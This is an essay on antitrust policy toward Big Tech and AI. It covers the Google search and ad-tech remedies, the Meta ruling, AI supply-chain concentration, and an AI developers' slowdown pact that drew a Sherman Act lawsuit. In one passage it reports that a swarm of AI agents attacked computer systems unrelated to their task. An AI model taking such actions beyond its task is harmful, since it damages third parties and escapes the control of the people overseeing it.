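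Wu's proposed ban would not apply to that merger, because five firms would remain. But it would forbid the merger from four firms to three, regardless of what the companies could prove. The agencies' approach therefore covers more deals but is less strict about each. It is also not entirely new, since the Reagan administration used the figures of 1,800 and 100 in its 1982 guidelines.

Andrew Ferguson, whom Trump made FTC chairman in January 2025, kept the 2023 guidelines, and the Justice Department was still citing them in October 2026. The guidelines do not bind judges, but judges cited them in late 2024 when blocking two large mergers, one between the supermarket chains Kroger and Albertsons and the other between the handbag makers Tapestry and Capri. Both deals would probably have failed under the older limits too.

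### Google loses twice and stays whole

The Justice Department sued Google over its search engine in 2020. Google was paying Apple and other companies more than $26 billion a year to make it the exclusive default on their browsers and phones. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that these contracts illegally maintained its monopoly. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026) summarizes his findings. A search engine improves by learning what people look for and which results they choose. Better results attract more users and more advertising, which pays for more default contracts. The contracts closed about half the market to competitors, who could not gather enough data to catch up. Google's share of American searches rose from 80 percent in 2009 to nearly 90 percent in 2020, while Microsoft's Bing had 6 percent.

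The government asked Mehta to make Google sell its Chrome browser. He refused in September 2025, but he banned exclusive contracts and ordered Google to share some of its search data with competitors and supply them with search results. He still let Google pay to be the default search engine. The final judgment followed in December and lasts six years.

Generative AI influenced that outcome. Chatbots had begun to answer questions that people used to put to a search engine, and Mehta saw them as a potential threat to Google's dominance, which made him more cautious about rearranging the market. He also wanted to stop Google from dealing with this threat as it had dealt with earlier ones, so he applied the ban on exclusive contracts to its AI products and allowed AI companies that planned to compete in search to receive Google's data.

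The U.S. Department of Justice, by contrast, argues that Google can use its monopoly profits to outbid AI companies for the default position, and that the opportunity for competition may soon close. Mehta also recognized that phone and browser companies would have reason to stay with Google because it could pay more. He rejected a ban on payments mainly because losing the money would hurt those companies, but said he might reconsider.

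The other case concerned advertising on websites. Google owns DFP, the leading software that publishers use to manage their advertising space, and AdX, an exchange where advertisers bid for that space. In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled that Google had illegally monopolized both markets and tied the two products together. The government wanted Google to sell AdX within a year, publish the code that runs DFP's final auction, and sell the rest of DFP if those steps failed to restore competition. Brinkema rejected all three proposals on 2 September 2026 (PPC Land, *DOJ loses AdX divestiture bid as Brinkema accepts behavioral remedies*, 2026).

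In her opinion, Judge Brinkema called a forced sale "neither realistic nor needed", according to TechSpot's *A judge ruled Google broke antitrust law*. She thought that a breakup would be too complex and too much work for Google, Montoya (2026) explains in *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech*. No buyer had committed to AdX, and she agreed with Google that courts do not break up companies for tying. She was also concerned about time, and said at closing arguments that conduct remedies could start during an appeal, while a breakup probably could not, Digiday's *Ad Tech Briefing* reported. She added in her opinion that disruption from AI might overtake a long effort to break up the business.

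Google must instead let competing exchanges and publisher software work with its own on equal terms, share more auction data, and stop steering bids from its most popular advertising tool to its own exchange. A monitor will supervise it for six years, though the government wanted fifteen. This is the kind of remedy Wu distrusts. Montoya notes that the government had shown Google inventing new tactics whenever it gave up old ones. Brinkema did not think that ensuring the conduct could not recur was enough to justify a breakup.

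The search remedy did not alarm investors. The share price of Google's parent company rose 45 percent in the year after Mehta's decision, according to ABC News' *Judge orders changes to Google's digital ads business* (2026). Much of that rise probably reflects Google's success in AI, so it is weak evidence about the remedy.

Neither case is over. Google appealed the search ruling in January 2026, and the Justice Department and a group of states filed their own appeals in February. By late October the appeals court had not scheduled oral argument. In its appeal, the department seeks a ban on default payments but not the sale of Chrome. Google has said it will appeal the advertising ruling, and Law360's *DOJ Touts 'Substantial' Ad Tech Fix, Leaves Room For Appeal* reported in September that the department might appeal the court's refusal to order a breakup.

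### Meta wins

The case closest to Wu's proposals began in December 2020, when the FTC sued to separate Instagram and WhatsApp from Facebook. Judge James Boasberg ruled for the company, now called Meta, in November 2025.

The FTC argued that Meta had a monopoly in "personal social networking", meaning apps for keeping up with friends and family. Under that definition, its only competitors were Snapchat and a tiny network called MeWe. Boasberg concluded that Facebook and Instagram no longer fit that definition. Posts from friends took up only 17 percent of the time Americans spent on Facebook and 7 percent of the time they spent on Instagram. They mostly watched videos from strangers, as they did on TikTok and YouTube. When one of these services went down, many of its users switched to the others. With TikTok counted in the market, Meta's share was too small for a monopoly.

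The law also required the FTC to prove that Meta had a monopoly at the time of the trial, regardless of whether it had one in 2012. Boasberg therefore did not have to decide whether buying Instagram had harmed competition in the years after the purchase. If an agency waits to sue so that it doesn't have to guess what a young company will become, the market may change in the meantime. The FTC appealed in January 2026.

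Two more cases have yet to reach trial. The FTC and a group of states sued Amazon in September 2023, accusing it of squeezing the independent sellers on its site and keeping prices high elsewhere. The judge set a trial for February 2027. The Justice Department sued Apple in March 2024 for making it hard to leave the iPhone, and in June 2025 a judge refused to dismiss the case.

### Why has no company been broken up?

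Barry Lynn, who runs the anti-monopoly Open Markets Institute, told Hendrix (2026), in *AI Hype Helped Google Dodge an Antitrust Breakup. What Comes Next?*, that Mehta and Brinkema "chickened out" while surrounded by opinion that Google had helped to shape. That is hard to test, and both judges had been willing to declare one of the world's most valuable companies an illegal monopolist. Lynn still regards the two rulings as huge victories and believes the lawsuits have deterred Google from further mergers.

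Mihir Kshirsagar, a former enforcer who directs Princeton's Tech Policy Clinic, said in the same interview that the government had prepared too little for the remedy stage. Google told the court that separating its systems would be extremely difficult, and the government lacked the engineers to answer convincingly. Google pointed out in its brief that the government's lead technical expert had admitted that Google's engineers understood the products better than he did. Kshirsagar wondered why separating the systems should take so long if AI writes code as well as Google advertises.

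There was some evidence on the other side. PPC Land reports that Google had studied shutting down AdX and opening up DFP's auction code, so it evidently thought such changes worth considering. Better engineering evidence might have changed Brinkema's view of what was realistic, but it would not have answered her points about tying law or the length of appeals.

Bill Baer, who once ran the Justice Department's antitrust division, and Tom Wheeler, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission, blame slow procedure. In *Too little, too late*, they argue that enforcement after the fact cannot keep up with technology markets. The Meta case fits this explanation best, since TikTok grew up between the purchase of Instagram and the trial. It also fits the advertising case, where delay was one of Brinkema's reasons for avoiding a breakup.

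Or these markets may have been more competitive than the government alleged. In *A “Minority Report” on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem*, Barnett (2026) argues that leading technology companies often lose their position suddenly, as Nokia and BlackBerry did after the iPhone appeared. He notes that the share of American teenagers using Facebook fell from 71 percent in 2014–15 to 32 percent in 2022. But in the same surveys, the share using Instagram rose from 52 to 62 percent, so part of Facebook's audience may have moved to Instagram, which Facebook had bought. Barnett's account also fits search poorly, because Google's share grew for a decade.

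I find the explanations compatible.

 

### How far do these cases test Wu's ideas?

The Google rulings tested Wu's proposals only a little, because the courts applied existing law. They count somewhat against his view that this law is too weak to deal with monopolies, since two judges used it to rule against a dominant technology company, one of them in a case about a search engine that is free to users.

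It isn't clear that Wu's own test would have changed the results. The test is for identifying illegal conduct, not choosing remedies, and Google lost on conduct without it. In the Meta case, Wu would still have wanted evidence of market power, so competition from TikTok would have been a problem under his test too. A stricter merger law might have mattered more, if it had stopped Facebook from buying Instagram in 2012 or WhatsApp in 2014.

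The Google cases did not test Wu's theory about buying rivals either. The search case was about contracts, and in the advertising case Brinkema declined to find that Google's purchases of DoubleClick and Admeld were anticompetitive. Congress has not enacted the four-firm rule or the market investigations. No breakup has taken place, so Google's six years of supervision cannot yet be compared with one.

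### "The Age of Extraction"

Wu's next book on the subject, *The Age of Extraction* (2025), argues that technology platforms began by helping other businesses and now take as much as they can from them. He still wants breakups, but he adds two other kinds of remedy (Eby, 2026, *Is Antitrust Enough?*). Line-of-business limits keep a platform's owner out of certain other businesses, such as those that compete with its customers. Utility-style rules treat the platform more like an electricity company, which has to serve everyone on fair terms.

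This is a change of emphasis from 2018, when Wu recommended breakups because they needed little supervision. By contrast, a regulator has to enforce utility rules for as long as the utility exists. The new position is closer to Theodore Roosevelt's regulated monopoly, although Brandeis also accepted regulation for public utilities. The shift makes sense because people join the network that their friends or customers already use, so one piece of a broken-up platform could grow dominant again.

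Eby, reviewing the book for *The Nation*, doubts that even this is enough. He thinks Wu attributes the platforms' power to lax regulation, when it also comes from their "marriage with Wall Street" and from Washington's dependence on them. Wu's 2018 agenda did touch on finance, though, by including the problem of funds that own shares in competing companies. And the government has sued the platforms despite this dependence. Eby himself writes that the Trump administration had continued every major case, while presenting them as a defence of conservative speech.

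His objection is more persuasive when it concerns what a breakup would achieve. After Standard Oil's breakup, its shareholders held stock in all the pieces, and Rockefeller remained the largest owner. Google's shareholders could likewise end up owning every piece of a divided Google, and the government would still need the services those pieces sold.

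## How is the argument against bigness now applied to AI?

Wu sees AI partly as a challenger that antitrust should protect. In Chicago Booth Review's *Are Big Tech's Regulators 'Cowards'?* (2025), an interview about *The Age of Extraction*, he said this protection was in some ways the most important thing about the Google search case. He said an AI search company might one day replace Google, and the case could stop Google from using Gemini, its own AI model, to dominate AI search. He compared Google, which bought the AI laboratory DeepMind in 2014, to the Greek god Kronos, who ate his children so that none could overthrow him. Without antitrust, he said, somebody would try to buy OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Microsoft had come close to doing so.

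Wu made the same argument about Instagram, an earlier challenger, and the solution he prefers is also old. For much of the twentieth century, the American government pushed the telephone monopoly AT&T out of one new industry after another, including broadcasting and computing, so that those industries could grow without it.

Wu is less sure about regulating monopolies as utilities, because a government that does so has accepted the monopoly and may make it impossible to challenge. He said this about platforms such as Amazon, well before AI companies asked for permission to coordinate. He also said that Google meant well in its early days but put its ideals in a letter to investors instead of its legal structure, and that shareholders gradually weakened those ideals. One of the hosts replied that OpenAI had the right structure, as a nonprofit, and escaped it. Wu conceded that a company might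 need both the ideals and the structure.

The more detailed arguments about competition in AI come from other people.

### From chips to applications

An AI product depends on several other businesses. Cloud companies rent out data centres full of chips, developers use them to train and run models, and other companies build applications on the models. Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, call these businesses layers and argue that several are highly concentrated. Nvidia designs most of the chips used for AI, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures most of the advanced ones. Amazon, Microsoft and Google run the largest clouds. Google also designs chips, trains Gemini, and owns the search engine and phone software through which many people reach Gemini.

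Slawson's *Monopolization in Generative AI Market* discusses two ways a company that is strong in one layer can hurt rivals in another. Input foreclosure means denying rivals something they need, such as chips or computing time. Customer foreclosure means cutting them off from buyers, for example by building one's own assistant into every phone. Judge Mehta's search remedy addresses customer foreclosure.

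Whether input foreclosure is profitable depends on what alternatives the developer and its customers have. Suppose, with invented figures, that a cloud company sells its own model and also earns $30 million a year by renting computers to an independent developer. If it stops serving the developer, customers worth $200 million a year in profit have to find another model. The cloud company gains if more than 15 percent of them choose its model, because 15 percent of $200 million is the $30 million it gave up. But if the developer can rent equally good computers elsewhere, its customers stay and the cloud company loses $30 million.

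The argument against bigness has been applied to companies that supply AI models to application developers. In June 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, cut off most of the coding tool Windsurf's direct access to them with only a few days' notice, after reports that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf. The decision hurt Windsurf but didn't close it down, because it could still offer its users other companies' models. Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026) argue in *To Unleash AI Innovation, Stop Model Providers from Picking the Winners* that control of the infrastructure will determine whether "oligopolists or entrepreneurs" build the applications of the future.

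Narechania and Sitaraman want rules in place before such disputes arise. These rules could bar a company from neighbouring layers or require it to serve every customer on equal terms. The Meta case is a good argument for this approach, because the market had changed by the time the case reached trial. *Antitrust & AI supply chains* raises similar concerns about companies extending their power across layers, but also discusses factors that could lessen the danger.

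But a legislator who writes rules early has to guess which layer will matter. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) makes this kind of objection in a white paper on AI assistants and agents, the programs that carry out tasks for a user. It opposes mechanically applying rules designed for Big Tech to them. If the guess might be wrong, a duty to serve customers on equal terms is safer than forced separation, because a company in a competitive layer loses little by obeying it, while separation is harder to reverse.

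### Investments that resemble mergers

Since Google bought DeepMind, the largest technology companies have mostly invested in leading AI developers instead of buying them. In January 2025 the FTC's staff published a report on three such partnerships, Microsoft's with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic, which together involved more than $20 billion. The investors received shares or rights to some of the revenue, and in some cases a say in decisions or a degree of exclusivity. The developers had to spend much of the money on their investors' cloud services. In effect, the investors exchanged computing time for part of their stakes, which investors without data centres could not do.

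The staff thought the deals could make it harder for other companies to get computing power and engineers, and harder for the developers to switch clouds. The investors could also learn technical and business secrets. People fear the same effects when a supplier merges with its customer, although in these deals the developer stays independent. The staff described these effects as risks and did not conclude that anyone had broken the law.

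The Financial Times opinion article *AI poses a new antitrust problem* compares Washington's support for Microsoft, Amazon and Google with its earlier leniency towards Facebook. Barnett, by contrast, sees the partnerships as an efficient division of labour, in which one side supplies computers and money and the other builds models.

Later deals partly support Barnett. OpenAI has signed large contracts with Microsoft's competitors, and Anthropic has taken money from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, so neither depends on a single backer. But it also means the same few companies hold stakes in several competitors. Google owns part of Anthropic, whose Claude competes with Google's Gemini. Wu raised a similar concern in 2018 about investment funds that own shares in competing airlines.

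Wheeler (2026) warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* that an AI crash like those that ruined railroads could let dominant companies absorb weaker ones through mergers unless regulators act first.

### Is AI a natural monopoly?

An industry is a natural monopoly if one company can serve the whole market more cheaply than several could. Narechania argued in 2022 that some uses of machine learning fit this description. Suppose, again with invented figures, that training a leading model costs $5 billion and running it for every customer costs $20 billion. One company could do both for $25 billion, while four companies that each trained a model would spend $40 billion in total.

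The extra $15 billion is wasted only if the models are identical and a single company would pass its savings on to customers. In practice, models differ, and customers benefit when developers have to outdo each other. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have leading models, so the market has not settled on one company, and anyone can download Chinese models that are only months behind.

The economist Jason Furman, who advised President Obama and later led a British review that recommended tougher rules for digital platforms, changed his mind about AI. In an essay that the Bretton Woods Committee summarized under the title *I thought I understood AI Companies. I couldn't have been more wrong*, he describes fierce competition, falling costs and customers who can switch easily. ICLE objects to intervening in such a market to prevent feared future harm instead of waiting for anticompetitive conduct.

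This is good evidence that models are not a natural monopoly now. It is weaker evidence about the layers below, because even a free model has to run on chips that someone owns. An essay published by Brookings points out that the companies that shaped the platform era are now central to AI.

The research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given score on an AI benchmark, a standard test of ability, falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a task that costs a dollar today will cost about 8 cents in a year. For anyone who applies the consumer welfare standard, these falling prices are an almost complete answer to the argument against bigness in AI, at least while quality is also rising.

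Falling AI prices would not have satisfied Brandeis, whose objection to bigness did not rest on prices. Kerosene became much cheaper while Standard Oil was taking over the industry. Epoch's figure also measures the price of a fixed level of ability, but people who worry about the political power of AI companies are mostly concerned with the newest systems, which a few companies control and others cannot yet match.

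Still, falling prices matter politically. If thousands of organizations can soon afford what only three could do last year, any one company's advantage is short-lived. A leader's power then depends on how far ahead it is and how much it can do before others catch up, both of which could change in a slowdown.

### The request for an exemption

Safety researchers had worried about antitrust for some time. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argued that AI developers could reduce catastrophic risks by testing models together and sharing information, but that fear of antitrust scrutiny might deter them. In June 2026 Anthropic raised the possibility of a coordinated pause in development, and Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warned that the law might prevent it. According to Fortune (2026), more than 1,200 employees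 of leading AI companies asked the government the next month to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that companies must slow the rate at which they make models more capable. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had recently attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. He thought an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the danger.

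His plan had three steps:

- Outside evaluators would work inside each company with the same access as employees. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
- Democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

The second step raised the antitrust problem. According to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), Amodei wrote that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind responded favourably the same day. Altman soon added that OpenAI did not think it had to wait for an exemption, and OpenAI's policy chief confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and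 Google DeepMind for several weeks.

On 18 September, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued all four companies under section 1 of the Sherman Act. They accept that each company may slow down on its own or lobby for regulation, but say that competitors may not agree to improve their products more slowly. The complaint relies almost entirely on public statements (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). The plaintiffs cite Amodei's remark about a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the risk.

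That remark is weak evidence, since a cautious company would ask the same question before agreeing to anything. A company can also praise a rival's essay without agreeing to follow it. The weeks of private work are more promising for the plaintiffs, but the plaintiffs would need to show that the companies discussed limits on progress and not just topics such as how to test models.

If they can prove such an agreement, good intentions may not be a sufficient defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered an engineers' society's rule that stopped its members from bidding against each other on price. The society said price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court replied that a defendant cannot justify a restraint by arguing that competition itself is harmful, and that such arguments belong in Congress. Cooperation on safety also has an awkward precedent. In 1969 the Justice Department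 accused American carmakers of conspiring for years to delay pollution controls, under cover of a joint research programme, and the carmakers settled.

Brandeis was more tolerant of cooperation among competitors than many of his admirers are. In 1921 he dissented when the Supreme Court ruled against hundreds of hardwood producers for sharing information about prices and output. He feared that small firms that could not cooperate would merge instead. Because his sympathy was for small firms, the dissent gives little support for cooperation among some of the world's most valuable companies.

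Few in Washington supported the request. Huamani quotes Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, saying there was "no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption. President Trump rejected regulation and said that strong rules would bankrupt the companies. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported a different complaint from his administration, that the companies were seeking a "moat," business slang for whatever protects a company from competitors. It also reported that AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption covering a coordinated slowdown. That is much more than Amodei's waiver for conversations, which makes the administration's suspicion easier to understand.

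Critics of monopoly were also suspicious of the call for an exemption. In the *Washington Monthly* article *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) dismiss it as "a ruse" and propose their own structure for safety talks until there is better leadership in Washington.

Several lawyers think the companies need less than they asked for. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. A Lawfare article proposes a safe harbour (a list of activities the law would protect) modelled on an existing exemption for sharing information about cyberattacks. In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked its contributors whether ordinary antitrust principles were enough or agencies should issue clearer guidance. Any of these might cover joint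 testing. An agreement to delay the release of better models is much harder to fit into existing law, because it directly limits what the companies compete over.

At the end of November, Amodei (2026) turned to legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The law he proposes would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, set speed limits to keep AI from fully taking over its own development, and pace progress more generally. A law avoids much of the antitrust problem, since companies that obey the same statute are not making a private agreement. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that the proposal had a chilly reception outside Anthropic. AI legislation had largely stalled by then, but Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, thinks that could change when Democrats take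 control of Congress in January 2027.

### Would a slowdown entrench the leaders?

*How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (Allyn, 2026) cites critics who say a slowdown could strengthen the leading AI companies just as others are trying to catch up. The effect would depend on which companies have to slow down.

Suppose a smaller developer is six months behind the leaders. If they halve their pace and it keeps its own, it catches up in a year. A private pact among the leaders to slow down would therefore tend to help companies outside it, provided the members did not also use their meetings to fix prices or restrict access to their models. But if a law halves everyone's pace, the smaller developer stays just as far behind and needs a year to reach the leaders' current position. It also has to pay for audits and evaluators out of a smaller income.

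A voluntary pact to slow AI development will not last if outsiders overtake its members. A law that binds every developer is more likely to work, but it is also more likely to preserve the current ranking of companies. Congress could exempt weaker developers until they approach the leaders' capabilities, which would let them catch up with the leaders but not overtake them.

Another problem is that an American law does not bind Chinese companies. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement.

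Spreading AI more widely has the opposite advantages and dangers to concentrating it. If anyone can download a capable model, no single company can decide who uses it or on what terms. Fortune (2026) reported in August that the investor David Sacks, whom Trump had made his AI adviser, accused Amodei of believing that frontier AI is "too powerful to distribute". Sacks also said that a regulatory agency would make models wait in long queues for approval. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Anthropic Armageddon* suggests that Amodei's fears conveniently hurt his competition.

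But its developer cannot take it back or watch how people use it, and users can often remove its safeguards. Amodei argues that when many organizations can build powerful AI, safety depends heavily on the choices each of them makes. Suppose each developer has a 2 percent chance of releasing something disastrous, independently of the others. With five developers, the chance that at least one does so is about 10 percent:

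1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 0.10

With fifty developers, the figure is about 64 percent. Real developers are not equally careful or capable, and wider access also gives defenders better tools. The calculation also leaves out the harm that five companies could do with the power they would have.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, and calls the present race "a recipe for the worst possible outcomes". But he does not think the industry should police itself, and he points out that Anthropic is winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Legislation would address his objection to self-policing better than a private agreement would, though Congress would still have to get much of its technical advice from the companies it was slowing down.
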